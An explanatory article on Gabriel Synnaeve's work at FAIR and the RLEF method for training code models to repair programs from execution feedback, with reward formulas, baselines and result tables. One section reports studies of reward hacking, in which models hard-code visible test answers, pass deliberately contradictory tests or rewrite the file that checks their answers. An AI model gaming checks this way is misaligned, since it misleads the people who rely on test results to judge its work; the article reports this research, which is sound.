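# Gabriel Synnaeve's research on execution feedback and reinforcement learning for code models

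## Code models and the failure of self-repair before October 2024

Gabriel Synnaeve is a computer scientist who worked on code-generating language models at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory. He is the last author of RLEF, an October 2024 method that trains a language model to write a program, read what happened when the program ran, and fix it. According to his Facebook AI staff profile, *Gabriel Synnaeve*, he received a doctorate from the University of Grenoble in 2012 for work on Bayesian models for real-time strategy games, and his bot finished fourth in that year's AIIDE StarCraft competition. He then studied how babies acquire language as a postdoctoral fellow at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, and joined FAIR in 2015. His papers in ML Anthology's *Synnaeve, Gabriel* cover StarCraft, then speech recognition and, from 2022, code. In 2025 he was last author of the paper on the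 Code World Model, a model trained partly on records of running programs. He and his co-authors on that paper are listed in dblp's *Gabriel Synnaeve* as the "FAIR CodeGen team".

### How a model writes code, and how to score it

A language model handles text as tokens, pieces about as long as a short word. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token; the software around it draws one, appends it and repeats. Code is text too, so a program comes out the same way as a paragraph of English, and because the draw is random, one prompt can yield many different programs. Training pushes the model towards the tokens that people actually wrote. For a prompt x and a program made of tokens y₁ … y_T, it minimises

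−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

No program runs when a code model is trained to predict the next token. A sorting function with one wrong index gets almost the same loss as a correct one because their text is almost identical.

The usual way to tell correct programs from incorrect ones is to run them on unit tests. A unit test calls a piece of code with a known input and compares the result with the expected one. For example, `median([3, 1, 2])` should return 2. Passing is evidence that the code is correct, but not proof, since a function that always returns 2 would also pass. Benchmarks therefore often keep some tests private for judging the final program, while the model may see the results of the public tests as it works.

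Reinforcement learning lets such results shape the model itself. The model (the "policy", in the field's vocabulary) writes a whole program y, the tests turn it into a number, the reward R(x, y), and training raises the reward to be expected. The basic update follows the gradient

E[(R(x, y) − b) ∇ log p(y | x)],

where b is a baseline, an estimate of the usual reward on that problem. Programs that beat the baseline become more probable, and programs that fall short of it become less so. Next-token training needs a finished answer to copy. Here a problem and a way to check answers are enough, and the model's own wrong programs serve as training data.

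Code models sample programs at random, so a score means little without the number of attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. Chen, Tworek, Jun and colleagues (2021) introduced HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems, in the OpenAI paper *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They estimated pass@k by generating m programs for each problem, counting the c correct ones and computing 1 − C(m−c, k)/C(m, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

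Suppose a model writes ten programs for one problem and three of them are correct. Then pass@1 is 30%, and pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or about 71%. But a user who has three programs still has to pick one to submit. The measure n@k accounts for this choice. It is the expected share of problems solved when n solutions are chosen from k responses. Suppose five of the seven wrong programs fail the public tests and the other two pass. If the user draws three of the ten programs and submits a random one from those that pass the public tests, it will be correct 55% of the time, so 1@3 for this selection method is 55%. This is lower than the pass@3 of 71% because some wrong programs pass the public tests.

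All this matters for self-repair, in which a model corrects its own faulty program after reading execution feedback, meaning text that describes what happened when the program ran (a wrong output, an error message, a timeout). A model that writes one program and then repairs it twice has used three responses. The fair comparison is with three fresh programs, because the sample budget, the total number of responses allowed per problem, is then the same. Take the smallest case, with two responses and one problem. If a fresh attempt succeeds with probability p, and a repair of a failed attempt succeeds with probability r, then repair solves the problem with probability p + (1 − p)r and resampling with p + (1 − p)p. Repair wins only if r is greater than p. A model has to do better with its own broken program and an error message in front of it than with a blank page, which sounds easy and in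 2023 often wasn't. (Counting responses even flatters repair a little, since the prompt for a repair also contains the old program and the feedback, and those tokens cost money.)

### Code Llama and CRUXEval

Before Synnaeve's group used execution as a reward, they used it to filter training data. In *Leveraging Automated Unit Tests for Unsupervised Code Translation*, Rozière, Zhang, Charton and colleagues (2022) had a model translate functions between programming languages, ran automatically generated tests on the translations, and trained the model further on the translations that passed.

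The same idea appears in Code Llama, the family of open-weight code models that Meta released in August 2023. Code Llama is credited to 25 authors. Rozière, the first author, started the project, according to Meta AI's *Baptiste Roziere*. The notice for Synnaeve (2024), *Grounding LLMs in Code Execution*, a keynote at a NeurIPS programming competition, describes Synnaeve, the last author, as its lead researcher.

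In *Code Llama*, Rozière, Gehring, Gloeckle and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2, Meta's general language model, on a further 500 billion tokens, mostly code. The first release included models with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter version with extra Python training beat Llama 2 70B, a model ten times larger, on HumanEval, so specialised data made up for much of the difference in size. For the instruction-following version, the team prompted Llama 2 for tens of thousands of interview-style programming questions. For each question, the smallest Code Llama wrote unit tests and ten solutions, and the team kept the first solution that passed, which left about 14,000 examples. The team used execution to select training examples but never showed the model an error message.

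Code Llama's scores also rose sharply with more attempts. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 33.5% of HumanEval problems with one attempt and 85.9% with a hundred. It could therefore produce a correct program for most of the problems it failed at first, and the difficulty was doing so in fewer attempts. Any repair method has to compete with the gains from simply making more attempts. The scores are now dated, as these models are small and weak by the standards of 2026.

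To repair a program, a model has to work out what it does, which writing code doesn't obviously require. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière, Leather et al., 2024), which Synnaeve co-authored, tests this ability directly. It uses 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, selected from a larger set that Code Llama 34B generated along with example inputs. In one task, the model gets a function and an input and must predict the output. In the other, it gets the function and an output and must find an input that would produce that output. Both tasks require only following the code line by line, not knowledge of libraries or clever algorithms.

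On CRUXEval, Code Llama 34B correctly predicted 46% of the outputs and 50% of the inputs on the first try. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, reached 81% and 75% when it reasoned step by step before answering. Among the 20 models compared, many recent ones with high HumanEval scores had not improved as much on CRUXEval, so their skill at tracing programs had not kept pace with their skill at writing them. A model that mispredicts a ten-line function about half the time is poorly equipped to find its own bugs by reading, which is a good reason to run the code and give the model the result.

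### Rewards from unit tests

Le, Wang, Gotmare and colleagues (2022) had already used reinforcement learning from test results in *CodeRL*, a paper from Salesforce. They trained a 770-million-parameter model on APPS, a collection of 10,000 problems from programming websites. The reward was −1 for a program that did not compile, −0.6 for one that crashed, −0.3 for one that failed a test and +1 for one that passed them all. A single reward for a long program does little to show which tokens were at fault, so the team trained a second network, a critic, to predict the test outcome and used its token-by-token estimates to weight the update. The resulting system solved a little over 2% of APPS problems with one attempt and over 20% with a thousand.

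Two years later the base models were much stronger. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) mainly compares two ways of training on preferences and rewards. One is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy. As one test, the researchers used PPO to train Code Llama 34B on competitive programming. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems that Google DeepMind released with its AlphaCode system, their model solved 22.4% of problems with ten submissions chosen from a thousand programs (10@1k), compared with 16.4% for the 41-billion-parameter AlphaCode.

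The reward worked, but in both cases the policy learned to write a program in one go. During training, the execution result was reduced to a number used to adjust the model's parameters, and the policy never read what the program had printed or where it had crashed. A reward of −0.3 is the same for an off-by-one error and a complete misreading of the problem, whereas an error message can distinguish them, if the model can use it. CodeRL did include a repair step at inference time, in which a separate model received the failed program and a label for the type of error, but that model had learned to repair from ordinary examples, without reinforcement learning.

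### Repair against plain resampling

In 2023 it looked as if models could repair their own code. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Cassano, Gopinath and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 run its program against tests, write a short reflection on what went wrong, and try again. They reported 91% on HumanEval, against 80% for GPT-4 alone, and called both figures pass@1. That label is fair in that the model submits only one program at the end, but it leaves out the extra responses the model generates before then.

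In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested self-repair with Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on problems from HumanEval and APPS. The model first wrote a set of initial programs. For each one that failed, it received the error, explained the fault and wrote a corrected program, possibly several times. The team compared the pass rate with that of an equal number of independent samples, counting both initial and repaired programs towards the total.

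For Code Llama on HumanEval and GPT-3.5 on APPS, independent sampling matched or beat self-repair at almost every sample budget. Self-repair did help GPT-4 on APPS, but only when most of the budget went to generating different initial programs rather than repeatedly repairing a few. Ten initial programs with one repair each, up to 20 programs in all, gave a pass rate 5% higher than 20 independent samples. Two initial programs with ten repairs each, up to 22 in all, gave a pass rate 3% lower than 22 independent samples.

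Olausson and colleagues suspected that the models' explanations of their own errors were limiting self-repair, and two experiments supported this. Gains were substantially larger when a stronger model wrote the explanation and the weaker one still wrote the fix. The researchers also asked 16 human programmers to explain the faults in programs by GPT-4. In that experiment, 33% of GPT-4's repairs passed the tests when it used its own explanations, and 53% passed when it used the programmers' explanations. The study was small, but it indicates that GPT-4 could often make a correction that it could not work out for itself. The main result also applies only to models that were prompted to repair code without being trained for it.

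A second negative result came from Princeton in July 2024. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared deliberately simple baselines with three of the more elaborate systems with top HumanEval scores: Reflexion; LDB, which steps through a program in blocks and shows the model the values of its variables; and LATS, which searches over a tree of candidate solutions. The simplest baseline called the model again, up to five times, whenever its program failed the example tests in the problem description. A variant called "warming" also raised the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, a little with each try.

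Warming was as accurate as the best of the three systems, Reflexion, LDB and LATS. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more to run, and LATS over 50 times more. The baselines ran the code to decide whether to stop or try again, but never passed the output to the model. This suggests that most of the benefit of running the code came from knowing when to discard a program, and little from the model using the output to work out what had gone wrong. The results are strong evidence about cost but much weaker evidence about repair on difficult problems, because GPT-4 solved about nine in ten HumanEval problems with a few retries, which left hardly any hard failures to repair.

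Synnaeve had by then set out a different approach in a talk, *Grounding LLMs in Execution* (Synnaeve, 2024), which he gave on 23 May 2024 at a meeting on mathematics and language models at the Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques near Paris. His abstract begins with the remark that many of the properties people ascribe to language models are already present in the training data. He was interested in new "training paradigms" that would ground models "in the impact of those generations". Grounding here means making a model's next output depend on what its environment returned. For code, the environment is whatever runs the program.

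He drew a parallel with Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. A model proposes a step, called a tactic, and Lean either accepts it and shows what remains to be proved or returns an error, much as an interpreter does with a faulty program. Synnaeve had also worked on Lean, co-authoring *Temperature-Scaled Large Language Models for Lean Proofstep Prediction* (2023) with Gloeckle, Rozière and Hayat. He argued that, in both settings, feeding results from a more formal system back into open-ended generation could bridge the informal and formal uses of language models. The word "training" in the abstract is important because Olausson, Kapoor and their colleagues had examined models that received feedback only when in use, while the RLEF team, a little over four months later, trained the model to read that feedback.

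## How RLEF trains a model to use execution feedback

RLEF (reinforcement learning with execution feedback) turns a programming problem into a conversation in which success depends on the last program the model writes. In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) started from the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Instruct versions of Llama 3.0 and 3.1, Meta's open-weight chat models. These models already followed instructions and wrote decent code, so the team could begin reinforcement learning without first collecting example conversations for them to imitate. The problems came from the CodeContests training set. The team dropped 669 that lacked public or private tests, which left 12,659.

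### One conversation, up to three programs

Each rollout begins with the problem statement and a request for a Python solution. The model replies with a program, and the training software runs it on the public tests. If the program passes them all, the conversation ends. If it fails any, the software adds a message about the failures to the conversation, and the model tries again with the problem, its earlier programs and the feedback on each in its prompt. It gets three attempts in all. The software then runs the final program on the private tests too, and the result decides the reward.

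The feedback follows a fixed template. For a wrong answer, it gives the input, the expected output and the program's actual output. For a crash, it gives the stack trace, Python's listing of where the error arose. Otherwise, it reports that the program took too long or ran out of memory. Every message then adds "Give it another try." The template contains no hint about the cause, and RLEF, unlike Reflexion, doesn't have the model write a diagnosis first.

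The paper's appendix includes a conversation with the trained 70B model. The task is to take two whole numbers, l and r, each up to a billion, and find the largest possible value of a mod b (the remainder when a is divided by b) where l ≤ b ≤ a ≤ r. The public test puts four pairs in one input, including 8 and 26, for which the answer is 12.

The model's first program used a formula. Unless l was too large, it printed half of r, rounded down, which is correct when r is odd but one too high when r is even. For 8 and 26 it printed 13 instead of 12, and the feedback included both the expected and actual outputs. The second program instead set a to r, tried every b from l to r and kept the largest remainder. This gives correct answers, but for 1 and 999,999,999 it needs almost a billion steps, or about two minutes, and the feedback was that execution took too long.

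The third program went back to a formula and used the smallest b greater than half of r, or l itself if l is larger. For r = 26, that b is 14, and 26 mod 14 is 12. Any b above half of r fits into r only once and leaves r − b, so the smallest such b gives the largest remainder. If b is at most half of r, the remainder is smaller than b and can't exceed that value. The program passed the public and private tests.

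### The reward

The reinforcement learning algorithm treats each whole response as one action. For response aₜ, written after the conversation cₜ, the reward is

Rₜ = rₜ − β log [π(aₜ | cₜ) / ρ(aₜ | cₜ)].

The task reward rₜ is +1 if the conversation ends with a program that passes every test, and −1 if it ends with one that fails any test. A response without valid code gets −0.2, and any other response before the last gets 0. The policy in training is π, the original Llama model is ρ, and β is 0.05.

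A program that passes 19 of 20 tests gets the same −1 as one that passes none. The penalty of 0.2 fixes a problem from the team's first experiments, in which models sometimes produced responses without valid code before the final one. Without the penalty, such a response would not by itself lower the reward, because +1 and −1 depend only on the final program.

The term with β is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the policy gives its response a higher probability than the original model would, the logarithm is positive and the reward falls. The penalty keeps the policy close to the original model and discourages it from settling on a single way to write each program.

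Computed this way, the penalty would grow with the length of the response. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small changes add up in the logarithm. If every token became 1% more probable than under the original model, the logarithm of the probability ratio would be about 1 for a 100-token program and 5 for a 500-token program. The penalties would be 0.05 and 0.25, although the policy had drifted equally far per token, and training would favour short responses for being short. The team therefore replaced the product with the geometric mean, which is the T-th root of the product for a response of T tokens. This averages the logarithms instead of summing them, so the penalty for both programs is 0.0005. The new penalty is quite mild, since a response would need tokens that are typically 2.7 times as probable as before to lose even 0.05.

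### From the reward to an update

The return of a turn is the sum of the rewards from that turn to the end of the conversation. Many reinforcement learning systems discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor below 1 for each step of delay. Gehring and colleagues set this factor to 1, so a success on the third attempt counts as much as one on the first.

The a mod b conversation comes from the validation set and so played no part in training, but the same rules would score it like this, leaving out the KL penalty:

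| Attempt | Result | Return | Return if attempt two had held no valid code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong answer | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | Too slow | 1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | Passes all tests | 1 | 1 |

A penalty in attempt two lowers the returns of attempts one and two. Attempt three comes after it and keeps its full return.

The baseline in RLEF is the value function V, a second network, which the team trained alongside the policy to predict the return from the conversation so far. The advantage of a response is the difference,

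Aₜ = (Rₜ + Rₜ₊₁ + … + R_T) − V(cₜ),

where T is the last turn. Suppose that V was 0.2 just before attempt two (an invented number). With rewards of +1 and −1, that corresponds to a 60% chance of success. The advantage of attempt two is then 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the update makes the tokens of the slow program more probable. Had the third attempt failed, the advantage would have been −1 − 0.2 = −1.2.

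The program that timed out is reinforced here, even though one conversation can't show whether a failed attempt helped the next one or was just followed by a lucky guess. Even a second attempt without valid code would have had an advantage of 0.6. The method relies on many rollouts to distinguish helpful attempts from lucky ones. The 8B run made 12,000 updates on 256 rollouts each, about 3 million rollouts in total, and over that many, the attempts that tend to lead to success should be reinforced more than the others.

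PPO adjusts the policy token by token, as the model generates text, but the value function makes only one prediction per turn. It makes this prediction at the last token of the prompt, and all the tokens of the response share the resulting advantage. Without discounting, these tokens also have the same return, so a token-level value function would change only the baseline, which would then vary as the model wrote the program. The team chose this combination because it worked best in early experiments, and the 8B model did solve fewer problems when they trained it with a token-level value function.

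PPO then limits the size of each step. For every token it takes the ratio q between the token's new probability and its probability before the update, and maximises

min(q A, clip(q, 0.8, 1.2) A),

where clip holds q between 0.8 and 1.2 and A is the advantage, rescaled to a standard range. Once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more probable, the objective stops rising and the push on that token ends. For a negative advantage, the push ends at 20% less probable. A few lucky programs in one batch therefore can't change the policy very much.

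### What it costs, and how to drop the value model

A training run took about 20 hours on 288 Nvidia H100 GPUs for the 8B model and 2,304 for the 70B model, or roughly 5,800 and 46,000 GPU-hours. In both runs, more than half of the GPUs (160 and 1,280) generated responses, and the rest did the training.

The value function adds to the compute needed for training because it is itself a language model. The team built it from the same Llama model as the policy and replaced only the output layer, so training has to update two large networks. In *MURPHY*, a 2025 paper from Amazon's AWS AI Labs, Ekbote, Lingam and colleagues called RLEF effective and the work closest to their own, but objected that the additional model significantly increased cost and complexity.

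Their alternative builds on GRPO, which has no value function. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight programs pass (reward 1) and six fail (reward 0), the average is 0.25, and the advantages are about 1.7 for the programs that pass and −0.6 for the rest. The group's average serves as the baseline, whereas RLEF has to learn one. FAIR also used a variant of GRPO to train its Code World Model, a year after RLEF.

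Plain GRPO trains on single responses, so Ekbote and colleagues extended it to several turns with MURPHY. The model writes eight programs for a problem, and each program's score is the share of tests it passes. For each program that fails a test, the model then sees the program and its feedback and writes eight repairs, for up to 72 programs per problem. The failed program takes the best score among its repairs. If it passed 40% of the tests and one repair passed them all, its score becomes 1 because it led to a correct program. RLEF's undiscounted return passes credit back to earlier attempts in much the same way, but along a single sequence of attempts, whereas MURPHY compares eight repairs of the same program.

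With three tries per problem, MURPHY raised the HumanEval score of OLMo 2 7B, an open model, to 52%, compared with 44% for GRPO with the same 72 programs per problem. On the harder BigCodeBench, however, the same model did better with ordinary GRPO. The tree of attempts also takes a lot of computation. The longer version of *MURPHY* (2025) describes a way to discard uninformative branches before the update, which shortened each training step by 21%, but it still lists the extra computation over GRPO as a limitation. Neither version compares MURPHY with RLEF directly, and the longer one gives the computing budget as the reason. The objection is therefore plausible, but nobody has measured the saving. Dropping the value model would reduce the load on the training GPUs, which were the smaller part of RLEF's hardware, but sampling more programs per problem would increase the load on the rest.

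### What the private tests prevent, and what they don't

RLEF's feedback contains the expected outputs for the public tests, so a program can pass them by copying those outputs. In the a mod b conversation, the second program could have checked for the public input and printed the four expected outputs. It would have passed the public test and ended the conversation, but then failed the private tests and received a reward of −1. Gehring and colleagues give this shortcut as one of two reasons for keeping separate tests. The other is that a few public tests run faster than the full set. The policy also can't edit the tests, because its only output is a program.

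A wrong program can still pass the private tests. The AlphaCode team, who compiled CodeContests, reported in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) that 62% of accepted programs were wrong before they generated extra tests and 4% were wrong afterwards. They also warned that for many problems the tests still accept programs that are correct but too slow. RLEF's appendix contains what looks like a mild case. For a problem with up to 200,000 numbers, the model's second program passes every test, although the RLEF team would have preferred a more efficient method that builds each sum from the previous one. *CodeHacker* (2026) reports that the CodeContests tests accept about 99% of correct programs but reject only about 76% of wrong ones on problems with a single right output. The AlphaCode and CodeHacker papers judged different programs, so their rates are not directly comparable,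 but either rate means that RLEF sometimes gave its +1 reward to a wrong program.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for such errors in data already used to train a model, which consisted of a coding agent's bug fixes that were kept because they passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of these fixes alongside the reference fixes. In 19.4% of cases, the two behaved differently on an input described in the bug report, and an AI reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be plainly wrong. One recognised the tests' random numbers and returned answers from a stored table. No human checked these verdicts, and two other AI reviews put the share of wrong fixes at 6.4% to 10.5%.

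Several studies have measured how often models deliberately exploit tests, rather than pass weak ones by accident, all with models other than RLEF's. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of existing benchmarks to contradict the written task. A program that follows the written task must then fail, so every pass counts as cheating. They told the models to follow the written task and to stop if the tests were flawed. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the altered tasks based on real software repositories, though only 2.9% of those based on competition problems, which are closer to RLEF's setting. Hiding the tests reduced cheating on the repository tasks to almost zero, which supports RLEF's use of private tests. But letting models resubmit after feedback, as RLEF does, raised the average cheating rate on one set of tasks from 33% to 38%.

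Telling a model that its code will be accepted can affect cheating as much as giving it access to the tests. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents on altered competition problems of the same kind. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those who had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. When the instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. RLEF's reward already works this way, since passing the public tests only ends the conversation.

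Neither of those experiments involved training. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train models on arithmetic puzzles. A model could either solve the puzzle or rewrite the file that checked the answer, and the reward depended only on the check. Only two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to cheat, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5 7B now cheated on 96% of puzzles, while Llama 3.1 8B, from the same release as RLEF's starting models, stayed near zero.

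The habit also carried over to ordinary programming. On HumanEval, with up to three tests visible and the rest hidden, the share of passing solutions that hard-coded the visible answers rose from 4% to 41% for the worst-affected model. The result doesn't apply directly to RLEF, which had no fine-tuning stage through which bad examples could enter and gave its policy no test file to rewrite. Khalifa and colleagues leave open whether other tricks would emerge when a model sees only execution feedback, as in RLEF.

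## What RLEF's experiments show about self-repair

Gehring and colleagues evaluated RLEF on CodeContests problems not used for training updates, with 117 in a validation set and 165 in a test set. They chose settings and the final version of each model on the validation set, so the test scores are the fairer measure. Averaging over 200 rollouts per problem removes most of the sampling noise, but the test set is still small, with each problem worth about 0.6 percentage points. The team also does not report how much scores vary across repeated training runs.

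| Model | Measure | Before RLEF | After RLEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 8B | 1@3 | 3.2 | 12.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1@3 | 10.5 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1@3 | 27.5 | 40.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10@100 | 24.8 | 28.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10@100 | 50.3 | 54.5 |

With three responses per problem, the 8B model solved about nine more test problems after RLEF training, and the 70B model about 21 more. The team compared the 70B model with AlphaCodium, a system that takes GPT-4 through planning, test writing and repair. AlphaCodium solved 29% of the test set with five submissions chosen from 100 responses. The RLEF-trained model did better with far fewer responses, but Llama 3.1 70B already solved 27.5% with three before RLEF training. Much of the reduction in responses compared with AlphaCodium therefore came from a newer base model.

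The 40.1 score is in some doubt because the team list 40.1 in the results table but 38.0 in the text, in both the first version of October 2024 and the revision of February 2025. The abstract of the ICML version gives no score and replaces the earlier claim of new state-of-the-art results with "large performance gains". The 70B model gained more than ten points by either figure.

At 10@100, the 70B model's gain shrinks from 12.6 points to 4.2. Gehring and colleagues attribute this to lost diversity, since earlier research had found that reinforcement learning can make a model's outputs more alike. If the hundred programs are similar, they are less likely to include a correct one. The model without RLEF also has more chances to find a correct program at this budget, so there is less room for training to improve the result.

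### Better programs, more variety or real repair

A model can score higher after three turns without having learned to repair its code. Training may have improved the programs it writes without any feedback, or made its successive attempts more varied, so that it makes three different guesses instead of repeating one. Only a gain from reading the feedback would support RLEF's central claim.

To partly separate the effect of feedback from the effect of extra attempts, the RLEF team tested each model in two setups, each allowing three responses. In the single-turn setup, the model wrote three independent programs, and the public tests helped choose one. In the multi-turn setup, it saw feedback between attempts.

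| Model | Validation, single-turn | Validation, multi-turn | Test, single-turn | Test, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 9.4 | 8.9 | 11.6 | 10.5 |
| 8B, RLEF | 16.2 | 17.2 | 9.5 | 16.0 |
| 70B, untrained | 25.6 | 25.9 | 25.9 | 27.5 |
| 70B, RLEF | 25.8 | 37.5 | 30.3 | 40.1 |

(A second estimate, from 20 rollouts per problem, puts the 8B model's single-turn test score at 9.7 instead of 9.5.)

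On both sets, the 70B model scored about 10 to 12 points higher after training with feedback than with three independent programs, whereas before training the difference was under two points. In 2023, self-repair had often failed to beat this kind of plain resampling. GPT-4o, which had no RLEF training, scored slightly lower on the test set with feedback (24.3) than without it (25.3).

The 8B model's results are harder to interpret because the test and validation sets disagree. On the test set, its single-turn score fell, so the whole gain depended on having several turns. On the validation set, nearly all of the gain appeared in the single-turn score, and feedback added one point. The test result alone would suggest that the small model learned repair at the expense of first attempts. *MusaCoder* (2026), which describes training models to write programs for graphics chips, warns that rewarding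 the final or best turn encourages weaker first programs and heavy reliance on later correction. The validation result doesn't fit that explanation, and both sets are so small that it is hard to know which result to believe.

The team examined 5,640 rollouts per model to see what changed between attempts. Before RLEF, the models often resubmitted the same program even after receiving feedback about an error. After RLEF, they made much larger edits, measured by the overlap of short character sequences between successive programs. They also produced fewer wrong outputs on the first attempt, but more programs that timed out. Some of the gain could come simply from the greater variety that larger edits produce.

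To test this, the researchers gave the models random feedback. For each problem, they took an incorrect program for a different problem, ran it on that other problem's public tests and showed the model the result as if it concerned its own program. The conversation still ended when the model's program passed the real public tests, so the models lost the content of the feedback but still stopped at the right moment. Work by Kapoor and colleagues had suggested that most of the benefit of running code came from knowing when to stop.

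With random feedback, pass@1 fell, and it fell further as the team allowed more turns. Pass@10 fell only slightly. The trained models could still reach a correct program in one of ten rollouts by trying one idea after another, but they did so less reliably in any single rollout. So both the variety of attempts and the content of the feedback contribute. The test probably overstates the contribution of the content, because feedback about a different program's bug can mislead a model as well as leave it uninformed. A bare message that the program had failed would have been a cleaner control.

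The team also tested how the number of turns affects results. They divided a fixed number of responses among conversations of at most one, three, five or ten turns and selected ten programs to submit. Before training, the 8B model mostly did best with one turn, which is plain resampling. After training, both models did best with five, although training had allowed at most three. Longer conversations leave fewer fresh starts for the same budget, and a model that misunderstood the problem at the outset may need a fresh start more than another correction.

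Each problem has between one and seven public tests, with a median of one, so the model usually gets little feedback. In an appendix, Gehring and colleagues ran each program on 20 tests, some of them private, and showed the model up to eight failures. The 70B model's test score rose from 38.0 to 41.2, while the 8B model's fell from 16.0 to 14.4. The larger model seems better able to use the extra feedback, although it had also seen some of the tests used to score it.

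### Which parts of the method matter

The team also removed or replaced parts of RLEF for the 8B model. All the scores here are 1@3.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | 10.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.3 | 10.0 |
| Single-turn reinforcement learning | 10.2 | 10.9 |
| RLEF without execution feedback | 12.2 | 10.9 |
| Single-turn training plus a repair model | 14.8 | 12.6 |
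| RLEF with a token-level value function | 13.1 | 13.7 |
| RLEF | 17.2 | 16.0 |

For supervised fine-tuning, the researchers collected 313,639 successful conversations from the untrained 70B model and trained the 8B model to imitate the final response in each. This did not improve its test score. Putting example conversations in the prompt instead of fine-tuning lowered the score to 8.5.

The separate repair model was trained on 1.48 million failed programs, each paired with a correct solution to the same problem. It helped a little, but a single model trained with reinforcement learning to both write and repair programs did better. The 3.4-point gap amounts to fewer than six test problems, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the gap.

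The run without execution feedback had a test score barely above the untrained model's, but it differed from RLEF in two ways. The team removed the test results from the prompt, and they stopped ending the conversation when a program passed the public tests. The model always had to write three programs, and the last one counted, so it could replace a correct first program with a wrong one. The 5.1-point gap between this run and RLEF therefore combines the effect of the feedback with the effect of stopping after a success. The two effects could have been separated by a run that ended when a program passed and in which the model was otherwise told only that its program had failed.

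A good part of the 70B model's gain didn't require feedback in training. Single-turn reinforcement learning raised its multi-turn test score from 27.5 to 32.9, which is 5.4 of the 12.6 points that RLEF gained. The larger model could already use feedback a little, and practice on competition problems made it better at both writing and repairing code.

### Transfer to easier problems

Gehring and colleagues then tried the trained models on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short Python problems with extra tests. The models received feedback from the original tests and were scored on the extra ones. With feedback, the 8B model's score rose from 63.9 to 69.5 on HumanEval+ and from 60.5 to 63.1 on MBPP+. The 70B model's score rose from 75.0 to 80.4 on HumanEval+ and from 70.2 to 72.2 on MBPP+.

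Only some of these gains outside competitive programming are gains in repair. On HumanEval+, the 70B model scored 1.8 points higher with feedback than with independent programs, both before and after RLEF, so training improved its score equally with and without feedback. The 8B model gives better evidence that repair transfers. Compared with independent programs, feedback lowered its HumanEval+ score by 1.4 points before training and raised it by 2.0 afterwards. On MBPP+ the benefit of feedback grew from 2.2 points to 6.1.

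The RLEF team name two limits. RLEF improves a single program for a given problem, so it leaves open how to train a model on larger tasks that it must first break into parts. It also needs tests, which many programming tasks don't come with. In their summary for a general audience, they conclude that developers should use reinforcement learning to train models on the domains where the models will be used. The HumanEval+ results fit this narrower aim better than the aim of teaching a general skill of learning from feedback.

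### What prompting and imitation can do

In the same month as RLEF, an overlapping group at FAIR, again with Synnaeve as last author, published a study of models without RLEF training. *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* (Zheng, Decugis and colleagues, 2024) tested many combinations of prompts on CodeContests and a second set of competition problems. With the number of responses held equal, adding turns usually raised scores by less than two points and sometimes lowered them. GPT-4o fell from 27.6 to 23.1 at 1@3. For Llama 3.1 70B, allowing more turns kept raising pass@10, which doesn't count the extra responses, but a limit of three turns was best at 10@100, which does.

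Zheng and colleagues also varied the detail in the feedback, from a bare pass or fail to a debugger's record of intermediate values. With more detail, the models changed their programs less between attempts. Small changes can fix a minor bug but not a wrong algorithm, and for most models the simpler kinds of feedback worked best. They concluded that on such hard problems, understanding the problem helps more than repairing code with detailed feedback. This helps explain the larger edits after RLEF. In the a mod b conversation, for example, the model replaced its faulty formula instead of patching it.

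Prompting the models to reason before a new attempt helped much more than feedback alone. With this prompting, Llama 3.1 70B scored 31.5 at 1@3, and Llama 3.1 405B, which is almost six times larger, scored 40.1. The higher of the two scores for the RLEF-trained 70B model was also 40.1.

Zheng and colleagues also fine-tuned the 70B model on its own successful conversations, which were produced with the reasoning prompts but stored without them. The model's multi-turn 1@3 score rose from 24.1 to 29.7. In the RLEF paper, supervised fine-tuning did not improve the test score of either size of model. Its training conversations came from ordinary prompts, without the extra reasoning, which is a likely reason for the difference. The RLEF team's fine-tuning baseline was therefore weaker than it could have been, though 29.7 is still well below RLEF's score.

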